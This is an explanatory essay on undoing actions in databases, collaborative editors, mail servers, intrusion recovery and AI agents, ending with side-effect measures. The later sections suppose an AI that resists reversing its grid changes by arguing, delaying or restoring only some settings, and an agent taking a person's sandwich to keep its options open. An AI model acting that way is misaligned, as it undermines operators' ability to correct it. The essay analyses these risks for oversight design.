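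Some actions, such as dispensing cash, cannot be undone. Gray calls them *real* actions, and a system has to delay them until the transaction commits. It also has to hide the transaction's ordinary changes from other transactions until then. Otherwise a second transaction could read a change, act on it and commit before the first one aborts. Undoing the first would then require undoing the second, which is already permanent.

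Hiding a transaction's changes until it finishes works well if it lasts a second or two, as most did at the airlines and banks of 1981. It doesn't work for a travel agent who deals with an airline, a car rental firm and a hotel over several days. The customer sees the trip as one transaction, but each company treats its own booking as complete, so the agent can't abort it and has to run a *compensating transaction*, such as a cancellation. Gray proposed that each step record in a log how to compensate for it. If all else failed, he wrote, the compensating transaction might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

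In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, a series of transactions that commit one by one, so other users can see the results of each before the series has finished. If a later step fails, the system runs compensating transactions for the steps that have already committed.

| Step | Result | Seats taken | Couple has paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book two seats | succeeds | 100 | $600 |
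| Rent a car | succeeds | 100 | $750 |
| Book a hotel | fails, no rooms left | 100 | $750 |
| Cancel the car | full refund | 100 | $600 |
| Cancel the seats | refund minus an $80 fee | 98 | $80 |

While the flight was full, another traveller asked for a seat. The airline turned her away, and she took the train. The number of seats taken is now back to 98, as it was before the couple booked, but it would be 99 if they had never booked. The airline has restored the earlier state but lost a sale, and the couple have lost $80.

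The order of the steps affects how much has to be undone. If the travel agent had tried to book the hotel first, the saga would have ended there with nothing to undo. It usually makes sense to start with steps that are likely to fail or cheap to cancel, and to leave those that are expensive to cancel until last.

A compensating transaction can also fail partway, for example because a computer crashes, and the couple might then be left with a car and no flight. Designers therefore require that a compensation, once begun, eventually finishes, even if the system has to retry it. But retrying could refund the couple twice if the system has lost the record of its first attempt. Gray proposes numbering each operation so that the system can check whether it has already happened and skip it if it has.

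### What counts as successful compensation

Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, set out the theory. Let *T* be the transaction to undo, *C* its compensating transaction, and *D* the transactions that used *T*'s results in the meantime. Starting from a state *S*, let *X*(*S*) be the state after *T*, *D* and *C* have all run, and let *Y*(*S*) be the state after a run of *D* alone. Compensation succeeds fully if

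*X*(*S*) = *Y*(*S*)

for some run *Y* of *D* alone. In other words, the database must end up in a state it could have reached if *T* had never happened. This is the counterfactual present again, limited to what the database records.

Compensation always meets this standard if the operations in *D* and *C* *commute*, meaning that their order makes no difference, and *D* would have carried out the same operations without *T*. Suppose a warehouse has 50 lamps and a clerk wrongly records a delivery of 30 more, raising the recorded stock to 80. The warehouse sells 5, leaving 75 on record, and the clerk then subtracts the 30. The recorded stock is now 45, as it would have been without the mistake.

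Suppose another program checks the stock after each sale and orders more lamps if there are fewer than 48. Without the mistake, it would have found 45 and placed an order. Instead it found 75 and did nothing. Subtracting the 30 corrects the stock record, but no order is on its way, because the program had already made its decision using the wrong number.

A compensating transaction can sometimes repair such effects itself. Suppose a report lists the average of ten orders as $1,800, and one of them, for $9,000, turns out to be an error. The compensating transaction can delete that order and correct the average to (10 × 1,800 − 9,000)/9 = $1,000 without reading the other nine. However, it can correct the average only if it has a record that someone calculated it, and it can't change what a manager decided after reading the report.

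When compensation cannot fully succeed, Korth and colleagues define a weaker standard. The designer chooses the conditions that matter, and any that would have held without *T* must still hold after the compensation. The couple's saga meets this standard if the condition is that nobody overbooks the flight, but not if it is that every traveller who could have had a seat gets one. The person who took the train may have had no say in choosing the condition.

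### Messages that have already left

Programs that work together by exchanging messages can sometimes all return to earlier states together. Each one periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of its state. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, explain what happens if one crashes. If it restarts from a checkpoint saved before it sent a message, the receiver has to go back to before the message arrived. Otherwise the receiver would have a message that the sender's restored state has no record of sending. The receiver may have sent messages of its own, so the rollback can spread from program to program until all of them are back at the beginning. This is known as the *domino effect*.

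This kind of recovery only has to bring the programs to a combined state that could have arisen in a run without failures, even if they were never in that state before. The goal is therefore neither their earlier state nor, strictly, the state they would be in now if no failure had occurred.

These rollbacks can't undo effects outside the system, such as ink on a page or cash that a machine has paid out. This creates the *output-commit problem*. Before a system releases an output, it must make sure it can recover the state from which it sent that output, whatever fails afterwards.

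Suppose a customer with $500 in her account withdraws $200. If the cash machine pays out before the bank's computer has safely stored the withdrawal, and the computer then crashes, it may restart with a balance of $500 while the customer holds $200 in cash. Storing the withdrawal first prevents this but makes the customer wait a little longer. As Elnozahy and colleagues point out, systems that often deal with the outside world face this delay often, and much of the work on recovery methods aims to reduce it.

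Solving the output-commit problem stops a system from losing the record of what it has done, but it doesn't help if an output was a mistake, such as cash paid out to a thief with a stolen card.

### How the cost grows as effects spread

Undoing consequences tends to become more expensive as they reach more people. Suppose an employee wrongly tells one person that a supplier is going bankrupt. Everyone who hears the rumour passes it on to two new people the next day and then stops. After *n* days, 2^(n+1) − 1 people have heard it. If correcting it takes a ten-minute call to each listener, the cost of reversal is:

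| Days since the first conversation | People to correct | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 3 | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 63 | 10.5 hours |
| 10 | 2,047 | 341 hours |

The action was the same short conversation in every row, but the cost of reversing it depends on when someone tries. A figure for that cost therefore means little without the date of the attempt.

The table also assumes that the employee knows who all the listeners are, but she knows only the first. She could ask him to pass on the correction the way he passed on the rumour. However, people may be less keen to repeat a correction. Even if each listener who gets it has an 80% chance of passing it to each of the two people they told, after ten days it will have reached only about 292 of the 2,047 people on average, or 14%.

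Some will also have acted on it. A shop that moved its orders to another supplier may have signed a contract there, and learning the truth doesn't release the shop from that contract.

Keeping a record of who relied on what would help. Gray describes a proposal by Charles Davies and Lawrence Bjork for a database that would store the chain of dependencies between transactions. If someone found an error, the system could send the corrected value to every transaction that had used the wrong one. Most people who looked at the idea were put off because they expected it to be slow, and Graham Wood of the University of Newcastle showed that the dependency records grow exponentially. Following every consequence may therefore be impractical even inside one database, and nobody keeps such records for conversations.

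### Reversals have effects too

The employee could reach far more of the listeners by publishing a denial. But if 50,000 people read it, including all 2,047 who heard the rumour, nearly 48,000 people will learn for the first time that anyone doubted the supplier, and some of them may believe the doubt rather than the denial. The supplier might therefore prefer the slow phone calls or no correction at all.

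Reversals can also be hard to reverse. When the couple cancel their seats, the airline may immediately give them to people on a waiting list. If it does, and a hotel room turns up an hour later, the couple can no longer undo the cancellation.

A reversal may also shift the loss onto someone else. Suppose a shop sells a sofa and orders a replacement from the manufacturer, and the customer then returns the sofa. If the shop cancels the order, it comes closer to its earlier state, but the manufacturer loses a sale it had counted on. If the shop keeps the order, it has one sofa too many. The customer gets a refund either way. Whether undoing the purchase includes cancelling the order is a matter of policy.

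Whether to reverse an action is a separate question from whether it was a mistake. The decision should depend on how the likely results of reversing it now compare with those of leaving it alone. A harmless error that many people have since relied on may be better left in place.

### Where AI agents' rollback stops

An AI agent based on a language model works from its *context*, the text of its instructions, its earlier steps and what it has read. *Revisable by Design* treats the context as the part that a system can always roll back, by cutting off the text at an earlier point. The paper sorts actions by their effects on the outside world. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing. Some, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse. Others allow only compensation, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. The rest, such as settling a payment, allow neither. Once the agent has taken an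 action in the last two groups, a better model doesn't help, although better tools might.

Actions that only read information can still have consequences. Fetching a web page changes nothing that the agent's owner would want to restore, but the site's operator can see that someone requested it. If a company's agent searches an outside service for "merger with" and the name of a rival, it may disclose the company's plans to that service.

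In the experiments in *Revisable by Design*, agents planned events, arranged travel or published reports with simulated tools. Partway through, the user changed the instructions in a way that conflicted with something the agent had already done. In another version, the agent had the new instructions from the start, which allows a rare comparison with roughly what would have happened without the wrong steps. Another language model graded the results from 1 to 5.

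| Response to the changed instructions | Average grade | Completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Knew them from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Went back only to the first conflicting step | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Carried on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignored them | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the first conflict worked about as well as starting again and wasted far less effort, but both left agents performing much worse than the agent that had never gone wrong. Some of that gap may come from leftover effects such as emails and fees, and some from agents running out of steps or planning badly the second time. The averages don't show how much each cause contributed. The tools were also simulated, so no real person read the emails.

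An agent whose context is reset along with the world may make the same mistake again. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, therefore restore the environment and the agent's current context to a checkpoint but keep a separate memory of what it learned. The memory holds the goal, facts about the environment, routes that worked and the reason for the latest failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, because that has changed. If an agent opened a drawer, took a key and then hit a dead end, it may remember after the rollback that it found a key there, but it must not assume that it still has the key. The agent treats observations that depended on undone actions only as history and has to check them again.

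This method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives on three sets of long tasks. It deliberately keeps one consequence of the abandoned attempt, the lesson the agent learned. That is usually harmless if the lesson is where to find a key. But if the agent read a confidential file during the attempt, the contents would stay in its memory after the environment was restored, unless someone removed them too.

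The method also needs an environment that the system can save and restore, which rules out most of the world beyond the operator's own computers. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give the example of a coding agent: a rollback can restore the code while a message the agent sent remains public. They argue for tracing each action from the permission that allowed it to its repair, because a system may have a good rollback for files and none for messages. The person who needs the repair may also not be the user. If an agent cancels the wrong passenger's booking, the operator has a complete record of the error, while the passenger may not know whom to ask for help.

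Shi and DiFranzo also examined 63 public papers, technical documents and similar sources about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent did, but only 2 clearly showed a way to recover from a wrong action, and only 1 clearly showed a way for users or other affected people to challenge one. They chose sources that were unusually detailed about how agents run, so the sample isn't representative, and companies may have unpublished recovery procedures. Still, someone deciding whether to let an agent act on its own would learn much more from these sources about how it keeps records than about how its mistakes would be corrected.

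## Undoing one action after others have built on it

Suppose the wholesaler's agent changes five prices in the shared list at nine o'clock, and a clerk adds a new product at half past nine. If the manager restores the version from before nine at ten o'clock, the five original prices come back but the new product disappears. To keep the clerk's work, she has to undo only the agent's change.

The undo command in most programs reverses the latest action first, then the one before it, and so on (last in, first out). This is safe for a single user, because by the time the command reaches a mistake, it has already reversed everything built on that mistake. On a shared document, it also reverses other people's work. If Ann and Bob make edits in the order A₁, B₁, A₂, B₂, B₃ and Ann wants to undo A₂, the command has to reverse Bob's last two edits first. Bob may be working on another page and not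 know why his edits disappeared.

Prakash and Knister point out in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* (1994) that even if the program put Bob's edits back straight afterwards, he might still see them disappear for a moment, and redoing them without A₂ may give the wrong result. In DistEdit, their toolkit for building group text editors, they also tried a command that reversed the latest edit, whoever had made it. Users often found this confusing because they usually didn't know what the latest edit was. If two people type at once, their edits may reach different computers in different orders, in which case there is no single latest edit to reverse.

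### Selective undo

*Selective undo* removes the effect of one past action and keeps the later ones. Like Korth and colleagues with databases, Prakash and Knister aim for the counterfactual present, here limited to one document. Their method needs three functions from whoever designs the editor:

- *Inverse* gives the operation that reverses another. To reverse a deletion, the program must have stored the deleted text.
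- *Conflict* determines whether a later operation depends on an earlier one, which here means that the two can't change places. Nobody can resize a circle before someone draws it, so the resizing conflicts with the drawing.
- *Transpose* swaps two operations that don't conflict, and adjusts their details so that the result stays the same.

To undo an operation, the program swaps it with each later operation in turn until it is last in the history, then carries out the inverse of the operation, as adjusted by the swaps. If the operation conflicts with a later one, the undo fails unless someone has already undone that later operation.

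In Prakash and Knister's example, a document starts as "abcd".

| Step | Document | Position of x |
|---|---|---|
| Ann inserts x at position 4 | abcxd | 4 |
| Bob inserts y at position 1 | yabcxd | 5 |
| Ann undoes her edit by deleting the character at position 5 | yabcd | – |

The plain inverse of Ann's insertion is "delete the character at position 4". After Bob's edit that character is c, so deleting it would leave "yabxd". If the two edits are reordered so that Bob's comes first, Ann's becomes "insert x at position 5", and its inverse correctly deletes x.

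Adjusting positions isn't enough when two operations change the same thing. Suppose a circle has a radius of 6. Ann doubles the radius, and Bob then sets it to 4. If Ann's undo halves the radius, the circle ends up with a radius of 2, which it never had. If Bob then undoes his edit, the program restores the radius from just before that edit, which was 12. If Bob had undone his edit first, the two undos would have returned the radius to 6.

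Prakash and Knister avoid this by treating any two edits to the same circle as a conflict, so Ann can't undo hers until Bob has undone his. That seems stricter than their aim requires. If Ann had never doubled the radius, Bob's edit would still have set it to 4, so the program could allow her undo and leave the circle as it is.

### Which edits conflict

In DistEdit, both strict and loose definitions of conflict caused trouble. At first, edits to neighbouring characters counted as conflicting. If Ann deleted a sentence one character at a time and Bob then typed something right after it, she couldn't get any of the sentence back. Bob's typing stopped her from undoing her last deletion, and each deletion stopped her from undoing the one before it.

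Prakash and Knister then let neighbouring edits change places, which sometimes scrambled the text. Suppose Ann deletes b and then c from "abcd", leaving "ad". She undoes the second deletion and gets "acd". To undo the first, the program must put b before or after c, and a position number alone doesn't show which is correct. One rule put b after c, giving "acbd". The opposite rule handled this case correctly but produced "acbd" when Ann undid the deletions in the other order. The solution was to give every insertion and deletion a marker that keeps its place relative to the others, even when no text is left between them.

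Better markers can't determine what undo should do in every case. Suppose Ann types "cat", Bob inserts an r to make "cart", and Ann then tries to undo her typing. The program could delete Ann's three letters and leave Bob's r, delete the whole word, or refuse and leave "cart" in place.

Suppose Ann types "cat" and Bob inserts an "r" to make "cart". Removing only Ann's letters would leave "r", as if she had typed nothing and Bob had still typed his letter, but Bob typed it only because "cat" was there. An editor that stores Ann's typing as three separate insertions can undo each of them and leave the "r". If it stores "cat" as one operation, Bob's edit conflicts with it. In that case, DistEdit tells the user about the conflict and moves on to the user's next older edit. Prakash and Knister also considered offering to undo the conflicting edits, preferably after showing the user what would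 change, since some of those edits may belong to other people.

Other dependencies leave no trace in the document. Suppose Ann rewrites the abstract of a paper, and Bob reads the new abstract and changes the conclusion to match. Prakash and Knister think Ann should still be able to undo her rewrite. They follow a principle from the researchers Gregory Abowd and Alan Dix, that undo shouldn't block anything a user could do by ordinary editing. This is reasonable, since Ann could retype the old abstract anyway. But Bob's conclusion would then no longer match the abstract.

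### Copies that merge

Some newer collaborative programs use *replicated data types*, data structures that merge edits made in parallel. Each device has its own copy, people can edit while offline, and any two copies that have received the same edits end up identical, even if the edits arrived in different orders. For text, a common approach is to give every character a permanent identifier. The program can then undo Ann's insertion of x by hiding the character with that identifier, without recalculating its position. If the program also hides deleted characters and keeps their places, undoing the deletion of b puts it back between a and c.

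Parallel editing makes undo harder in another way, because two people can undo the same action without knowing that the other has done so. Suppose Bob deletes the word "not" from a contract, and Ann and Carl, both offline, each undo the deletion. If undoing means inserting a new copy of the word, the merged contract will contain "not not".

One solution is to keep a counter for every action, which starts at 0 and goes up by 1 each time someone undoes or redoes the action. The action is in effect when the counter is even and undone when it is odd. Ann and Carl each raise the counter from 0 to 1. When their copies merge, the program takes the larger number, 1, and "not" appears once. If the program added the two undos together instead, the counter would be 2 and the word would disappear again.

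These rules ensure that all copies match, but people may still dislike the result. If Ann undoes "cat" after Bob's edit, every copy may well show the same stray "r".

### Rewind, repair and replay

Selective undo requires a record of every operation and a reliable inverse for each one, and a system administrator may have neither. If she misconfigures a spam filter, the server may lose or alter thousands of messages before anyone notices, and its records may be wrong too. Restoring a backup would bring back the old settings but lose all the mail received since the backup.

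Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, describe an email system that returns to a point before the mistake and then repeats what users did afterwards. It works in three steps:

1. *Rewind*: the system restores the server's entire storage to an earlier state.
2. *Repair*: the administrator changes whatever she likes, for example by correcting the filter.
3. *Replay*: the system carries out the users' recorded requests and delivers the recorded incoming mail again, this time on the repaired server.

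A separate program records each request before it reaches the mail server, so the record contains what users asked for even if the faulty server mishandled it. If the server wrongly rejected a message, replaying the requests can deliver it.

A repair may change things that users have already seen. To detect this, the system keeps a short fingerprint of what it showed them and compares it with the results of the replay, ignoring new messages and changes in message order. If a message that someone saw has changed or vanished, the system usually puts an apology and explanation in their mailbox. If a user deleted a message because of its content and the repair changed that content, the system typically cancels the deletion, notifies the user, and lets them decide whether to delete the message.

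Rejected mail needs more care because the sender normally gets a failure notice and may act on it, perhaps by phoning instead. Once the final notice has gone out, replay doesn't deliver the message, since the system has no record of what the sender did next. Brown and Patterson therefore delay the final notice, typically by four hours, and immediately send a provisional one explaining that the system will keep trying. If the administrator fixes the server in that time, the message arrives late but the sender doesn't have to do anything.

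They tested the system with 10,000 simulated users at peak load. Recording added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail. After correcting for a software bug, they estimated that the log would grow by about 4.5 GB a day, so a 120 GB disk could hold around three weeks of it. Rewinding half an hour of activity took just under ten minutes, mostly because of their storage equipment. Replay ran only about 1.3 times as fast as the original activity. At that rate, replaying a full day at peak load would take about 18 hours. During that time, users could read their mail but not change anything, and new messages would have to wait.

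### Recovering from an attack

Many actions taken after a mistake don't depend on it, so repeating all of them is wasteful. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, which repairs a Linux computer after an attack by repeating only the affected actions. During normal use, Retro records which programs read and changed which files, and periodically saves copies of the files. Once an administrator identifies the attacker's first action, Retro restores the files it changed and replaces the action with a harmless one. It then reruns later actions whose inputs have changed, checks which actions depended on their results, and so on.

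Kim (2014), in *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*, illustrates this with a password file. An attacker, Eve, adds an account for herself, the administrator later adds one for Alice, and Alice logs in. The recovery system, Retro, restores the file to its state before Eve's change and reruns the command that added Alice. Alice's login also used the file, but her own entry is the same as before, so Retro doesn't need to rerun the login.

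Kim found that without Eve's account, the rerun command would give Alice a different account number, and Retro would then have to repeat everything Alice had done since. Kim therefore made Retro try Alice's original number first. The repaired computer differs slightly from one that Eve had never broken into, but the difference is harmless and saves a great deal of work.

Retro repaired the damage in ten test scenarios. Six needed no human help, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo affected work by hand. In one of the last two, the attacker had replaced the program that handles remote logins, so every later login depended on the attack. Retro required the administrator to redo every session, which Kim concedes would be impractical on a real system. Inspecting the affected files might work better.

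If the repair changes what a program would have displayed, Retro emails the differences to the user who saw the original, even if that user is an attacker. In one scenario, a student alters a professor's grade file and an accomplice copies it. After the repair the copying fails, and Retro sends the differences to both the student and the accomplice. When the repair changes data that the computer sent over a network, Retro prompts a person to choose whether to ignore the change, send the data again or deal with it by hand.

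Running Retro on a website for submitting conference papers slowed it by 35% and produced about 4 GB of logs a day. Under the heaviest workloads, the slowdown was 89–127% and the logs reached 100–150 GB a day. The repair itself can be quick. Undoing a small attack on a log file took 0.3 seconds, and 4.7 seconds when the computer's records were 10,000 times as large.

Retro depends on someone finding the attacker's first action. Warp, a related system for websites, can instead start from a security patch that the administrator supplies. *Automated Intrusion Recovery for Web Applications* (Chandra, 2013) describes how Warp reruns past requests that used the faulty code as if the patch had always been in place. An attack that relied on the flaw then fails, and Warp removes its effects. Because Warp keeps old versions of each database row, it can roll back one wiki page without touching the others.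 It makes its changes to a separate version of the data, so the site can stay open during the repair, except for a brief pause at the end.

A malicious script on a web page can send requests in a visitor's name, mixed in with the visitor's own edits. To separate them, Warp opens the repaired page in a browser on the server and repeats the visitor's recorded clicks and typing. The script is no longer there, so its requests disappear, but the visitor's edits remain. Warp records which part of the page the visitor used as well as where the mouse was, so the replay can still work after small changes to the page. If Warp can't resolve a conflict, the visitor can, for example, cancel that visit to the page.

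*Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) measured Warp's overhead on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Warp reduced the number of requests the site could handle by 24–27% and used 2–3.2 GB of storage a day. If an attacker has already read data, neither Warp nor Retro can undo that.

### Later edits to files, code and databases

For AI agents that edit files, a simpler approach is to save a copy before each edit and restore it if something goes wrong. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens if someone else changes the file in the meantime. They compared three methods:

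- A *whole-file restore* replaces the current file with the saved copy.
- An *unchanged-only guard* restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit.
- A *three-way merge* uses the saved copy to work out what the agent changed, and tries to remove only that.

| Later edit | Whole-file restore | Unchanged-only guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
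| In a separate paragraph | Erases the later edit | Defers | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Defers | Defers |

"Defers" means that the method leaves the file unchanged, with the agent's mistake still in it, for a person to fix. Like DistEdit, the merge works only when the edits don't overlap.

Each result was the same for all four test files, but this agreement is limited evidence because the files differed only in their characters and line endings. The tests show what each method does in these situations, but not how often real edits overlap. The edits also took place one after another, so the tests didn't cover a save between the guard's check and the restore, which could happen in practice.

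Waghmare and Sufi ran similar tests on Git, which programmers use to keep successive versions of their code, and on the database software SQLite. They tried each situation with two sets of text and got the same result both times.

| What happened | Attempted reversal | Matches the starting state? | Keeps the later work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent created a table and someone added a row to it | Delete the table | Yes | No |
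| An agent changed one row and someone changed another | Put back the first row's old value | No | Yes |
| An agent saved a version in Git and a colleague saved another on top | Go back one version | No | No |

Deleting the table returned the database to its state before the agent acted, but it also destroyed someone's data. Restoring one row's old value undid the mistake and kept the other person's change, which is presumably what everyone would want, but it left the database different from its starting state. A test that only compared the database with its starting state would therefore approve the harmful reversal and reject the good one.

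In Git, the command to go back one version undoes the latest version, even if the mistake is in an earlier one. Here it removed the colleague's version from the project's current history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. A guard that allowed the command only if the agent's version was still the latest held it back, which kept the colleague's work. The reversal for the database row changed the value only if it was still the one the agent had written, so it left any later change alone.

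Undoing an action can also leave something behind even when no later work has built on it. If the agent saved a version partway through a Git merge, going back to it restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was under way. Deleting a table with automatic numbering left behind an empty table that SQLite had created for its own use.

Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a reversal needs two checks, one that the mistaken effect is gone and one that later legitimate work is still there. Restoring a whole file can remove the mistake but erase later work, while deferring keeps that work but leaves the mistake in place. Sometimes no automatic method can pass both checks. If a colleague has added a row to an unwanted table, deleting the table also deletes the row, so a person has to decide whether to move the row, keep the table or lose the data.

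Even a reversal that passes both checks can miss decisions that relied on the mistake, as when the warehouse program failed to reorder lamps.

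## Who is able to reverse, and actions only an AI could undo

The recovery system Retro can undo a small attack in under a second, but only after an administrator has found the attacker's first action. Besides a good tool, reversal requires someone who notices the problem, knows how to fix it, and has both access to whatever changed and the authority to change it back. That person also needs enough time, money and equipment, and must be willing to act.

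### The parts of ability

A party may have all but one of these and still be unable to reverse an action.

| Missing part | Example |
|---|---|
| Noticing | An AI agent changes a rounding rule, and a firm starts undercharging 3,000 customers by a few cents a month. An accountant could correct the rule in a minute, but nobody has spotted the error. |
| Know-how | A museum takes apart an old clock to clean it. The staff have every piece, the right tools and plenty of time, but no one knows how the pieces fit together. |
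| Access | An AI agent changes a router's settings and cuts off its own connection. It knows the old settings but can no longer send them. |
| Authority | An AI agent cancels an employee's building pass by mistake. The software would let it issue a new one, but company rules allow only the security manager to do that. |
| Resources | A town sells a playing field for $2 million. The buyer would sell it back for $3 million, which the town doesn't have. |
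| Willingness | A forum moderator deletes a long discussion. She could restore it with one click but thinks she was right to delete it. |

In the router and building pass cases, a person can reverse the action but the AI cannot, and greater intelligence would not help it do so. A technician can walk over to the router and press its reset button, and the security manager can issue a new pass.

Whether willingness belongs on the list depends on whose perspective we take. The moderator is able, in the ordinary sense, to restore the discussion even if she refuses. But the people who wrote it can't restore it without her, so her refusal obstructs them as much as a missing backup would.

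Several parties may each have only some of what is needed to reverse an action. An AI agent may know how to repair a payroll database that only the finance director has permission to change. Together they can reverse a mistake, provided both are available when it is discovered. Waghmare and Sufi avoid this complication by assessing whether one named party could reverse each action with the authority and recovery tools it already has. When Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, his ratings matched the project's draft list for only 75. One reason for the mismatches was that the two sets of ratings were based on different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery.

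### The argument for counting an AI's reversals

Suppose an AI system adjusts 60,000 devices on a regional power grid to reduce waste. The grid's operator has a record of every old setting. But changing the devices back in the wrong order could overload a line and cause a blackout, and only the AI can work out a safe order. One can argue that the adjustment is reversible as follows:

1. An action is reversible if someone can reverse it by available means.
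2. The AI is an available means of reversing the adjustment.
3. Therefore the adjustment is reversible.

Step 1 is reasonable because people use computers to restore files and cranes to lift fallen trees, and nobody thinks using these tools makes the reversals less real.

Step 2 is less secure. The AI may be unavailable when the operator needs it, because an operator who discovers that it has damaged the grid may first switch it off. The AI may also be mistaken. If it chose bad settings because its model of the grid leaves out a weak power line, it will use the same model to plan the reversal. Or it may be unwilling, and an AI that still considers its settings better might argue, delay or restore only some of the earlier ones.

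In each case, the reason for wanting a reversal also makes the AI less likely to provide one. The router is an extreme example, because the agent cut itself off by making the mistake.

### The chance of reversal when something has gone wrong

Suppose the AI makes 1,000 changes to the grid, of which 20 turn out to be wrong. The figures below are invented.

| Changes | Number | AI could undo | Share |
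|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 980 | 978 | 99.8% |
| Wrong | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 986 | 98.6% |

If testers picked changes at random and asked the AI to undo them, it would succeed 98.6% of the time. But the operator has no need to undo the 980 good changes. The probability that matters is conditional on the change having been wrong:

P(AI can undo it | the change was wrong) = 8/20 = 0.40.

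If the operator also switches the AI off after a quarter of its mistakes and doesn't dare to turn it back on, the expected number of mistakes the AI can undo falls from eight to six.

Suppose the engineers develop a slower procedure of their own that works for 90% of changes, whether or not the AI was right. It would score lower than the AI in a test on randomly chosen changes, but it can undo 18 of the 20 mistakes.

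The conditional probability is hard to estimate because mistakes are rare. Eight successes in 20 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64% for the true rate. Testers could get more evidence by planting errors. For example, they could give the AI a faulty model of a simulated grid, let it change the settings, and see whether it can restore the grid to its earlier state.

### Surgeons, databases and a second AI

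One could reply that people already depend on experts and machines to undo things they couldn't undo themselves. A patient with a metal plate in her leg can't remove it herself, but she may still call the operation reversible because a surgeon can. No clerk could undo a large database transaction by hand either. Very few actions would count as reversible if ordinary people had to be able to undo them unaided.

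This reply shows that a lack of skill on the user's part isn't a good reason to call an action irreversible. But if the patient's surgeon made a mistake, she can go to another surgeon, who probably won't make the same one. A database's undo function works equally well whether the clerk's entry was right or wrong, and it doesn't form a view about whether the clerk should want the entry back. The patient has an *independent* reverser, and the clerk has one under his *control*. The grid operator has neither. (If only one surgeon in the world could remove the plate, the patient's position would be much closer to the operator's.)

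The engineers' slower procedure shows that independence and control can matter more than skill, but skill is still necessary. If the procedure worked for only 30% of changes, it would undo about six of the 20 mistakes, fewer than the AI would.

A second AI system might provide the independence. A copy of the first would probably fail to undo the same 12 mistakes. An equally skilled system whose failures were unrelated to the first system's could be expected to undo about five of them. In practice, if the two systems were trained on similar data or given the same faulty map of the grid, the second would probably undo somewhere between none and five.

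The post *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* raises a similar concern. It reproduces a work of fiction's design rules for a limited AI. ("Corrigibility" roughly means that an AI accepts correction.) One rule is that the algorithm that checks whether a plan is safe must never be the same one that searches for safe plans.

Adding a second system can also create new problems. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia article on AI safety, describes one that it credits to Armstrong. Two AIs have the same task, and each would take over if the other did nothing. Each may therefore conclude that its own actions have almost no impact and are harmless, even though together the two AIs change a great deal.

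Adding a second AI answers the objection only if that AI tends to fail in different cases from the first, has its own access to the grid and the old settings, and does what the operator tells it. Even then, the operator depends on an AI, and may be reluctant to use it if nobody knows why the first one failed.

### Whose abilities side-effect measures count

Some formal measures count reversals that only the AI could carry out. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, gives the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can take it down again, but shorter agents can't reach it.

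Relative reachability measures how much harder an action makes it to reach each possible state, averaged over those states. It would treat an action that only the acting AI could easily undo as easily reversible, because Krakovna and colleagues define reachability using the best policy available to the acting agent. Turner's attainable utility preservation penalises changes in how well the acting agent could pursue other goals, using its abilities as a stand-in for people's.

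Neither calculation measures what people could do if the agent stayed off. Krakovna and colleagues treat doing nothing for one step as equivalent to being switched off for that step, but only to define their baseline for comparison. When they work out what is reachable from that baseline, they assume the agent is on again and acting as well as it can.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do other tasks in the same place. This is why one might count the agent's abilities when judging reversibility. For example, a robot that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. But this reasoning leaves out the owner who wants to arrange the flowers herself.

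An agent can protect its own options at someone else's expense. Krakovna told AXRP that an agent rewarded simply for keeping states reachable would have a reason to take away a person's sandwich before they eat it. Comparing the result with what would have happened anyway removes that reason, because the person would have eaten the sandwich. However, the comparison still covers only what the agent could do.

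Would a more capable agent rate the same action as more reversible? Suppose a vase can be on a shelf, on a table or broken. It starts on the shelf, and a robot breaks it, which the owner can't mend. The table below shows the relative reachability penalty for three robots, calculated without counting how long each step takes.

| What the robot can do to a vase | States it can no longer reach | Penalty |
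|---|---|---|
| Break it | Shelf | 1/3 |
| Break it and move it | Shelf, table | 2/3 |
| Break it, move it and mend it | None | 0 |

If reversibility means only that the agent can return to the earlier state, extra abilities can never make an action less reversible, because the agent can still do everything it could before. Relative reachability also counts lost opportunities, so a robot that can move vases loses more by breaking one than a robot that can't. But a robot that can mend vases receives no penalty for breaking one, although the owner is left with the same broken vase in all three cases.

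Attainable utility preservation gives the same three figures if the other goals are to get the vase into each of the three states. It also penalises actions that increase an agent's abilities, which may discourage the robot from learning to mend vases, though that penalty doesn't apply if the robot already knows how.

Krakovna pointed out on AXRP that discounting leaves some penalty when repairs take time. If mending takes ten steps, moving takes one and γ = 0.99, the third robot's penalty is about 0.06, only a tenth of the penalty for the robot that can move vases but not mend them. A penalty that stopped a weaker robot from breaking the vase might therefore not stop a stronger one.

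Arbital notes that as an AI's model of the world becomes more detailed, the AI may realise that every action affects almost everything. If a penalty for those effects then reaches its maximum for every action, it no longer influences which action the AI chooses.

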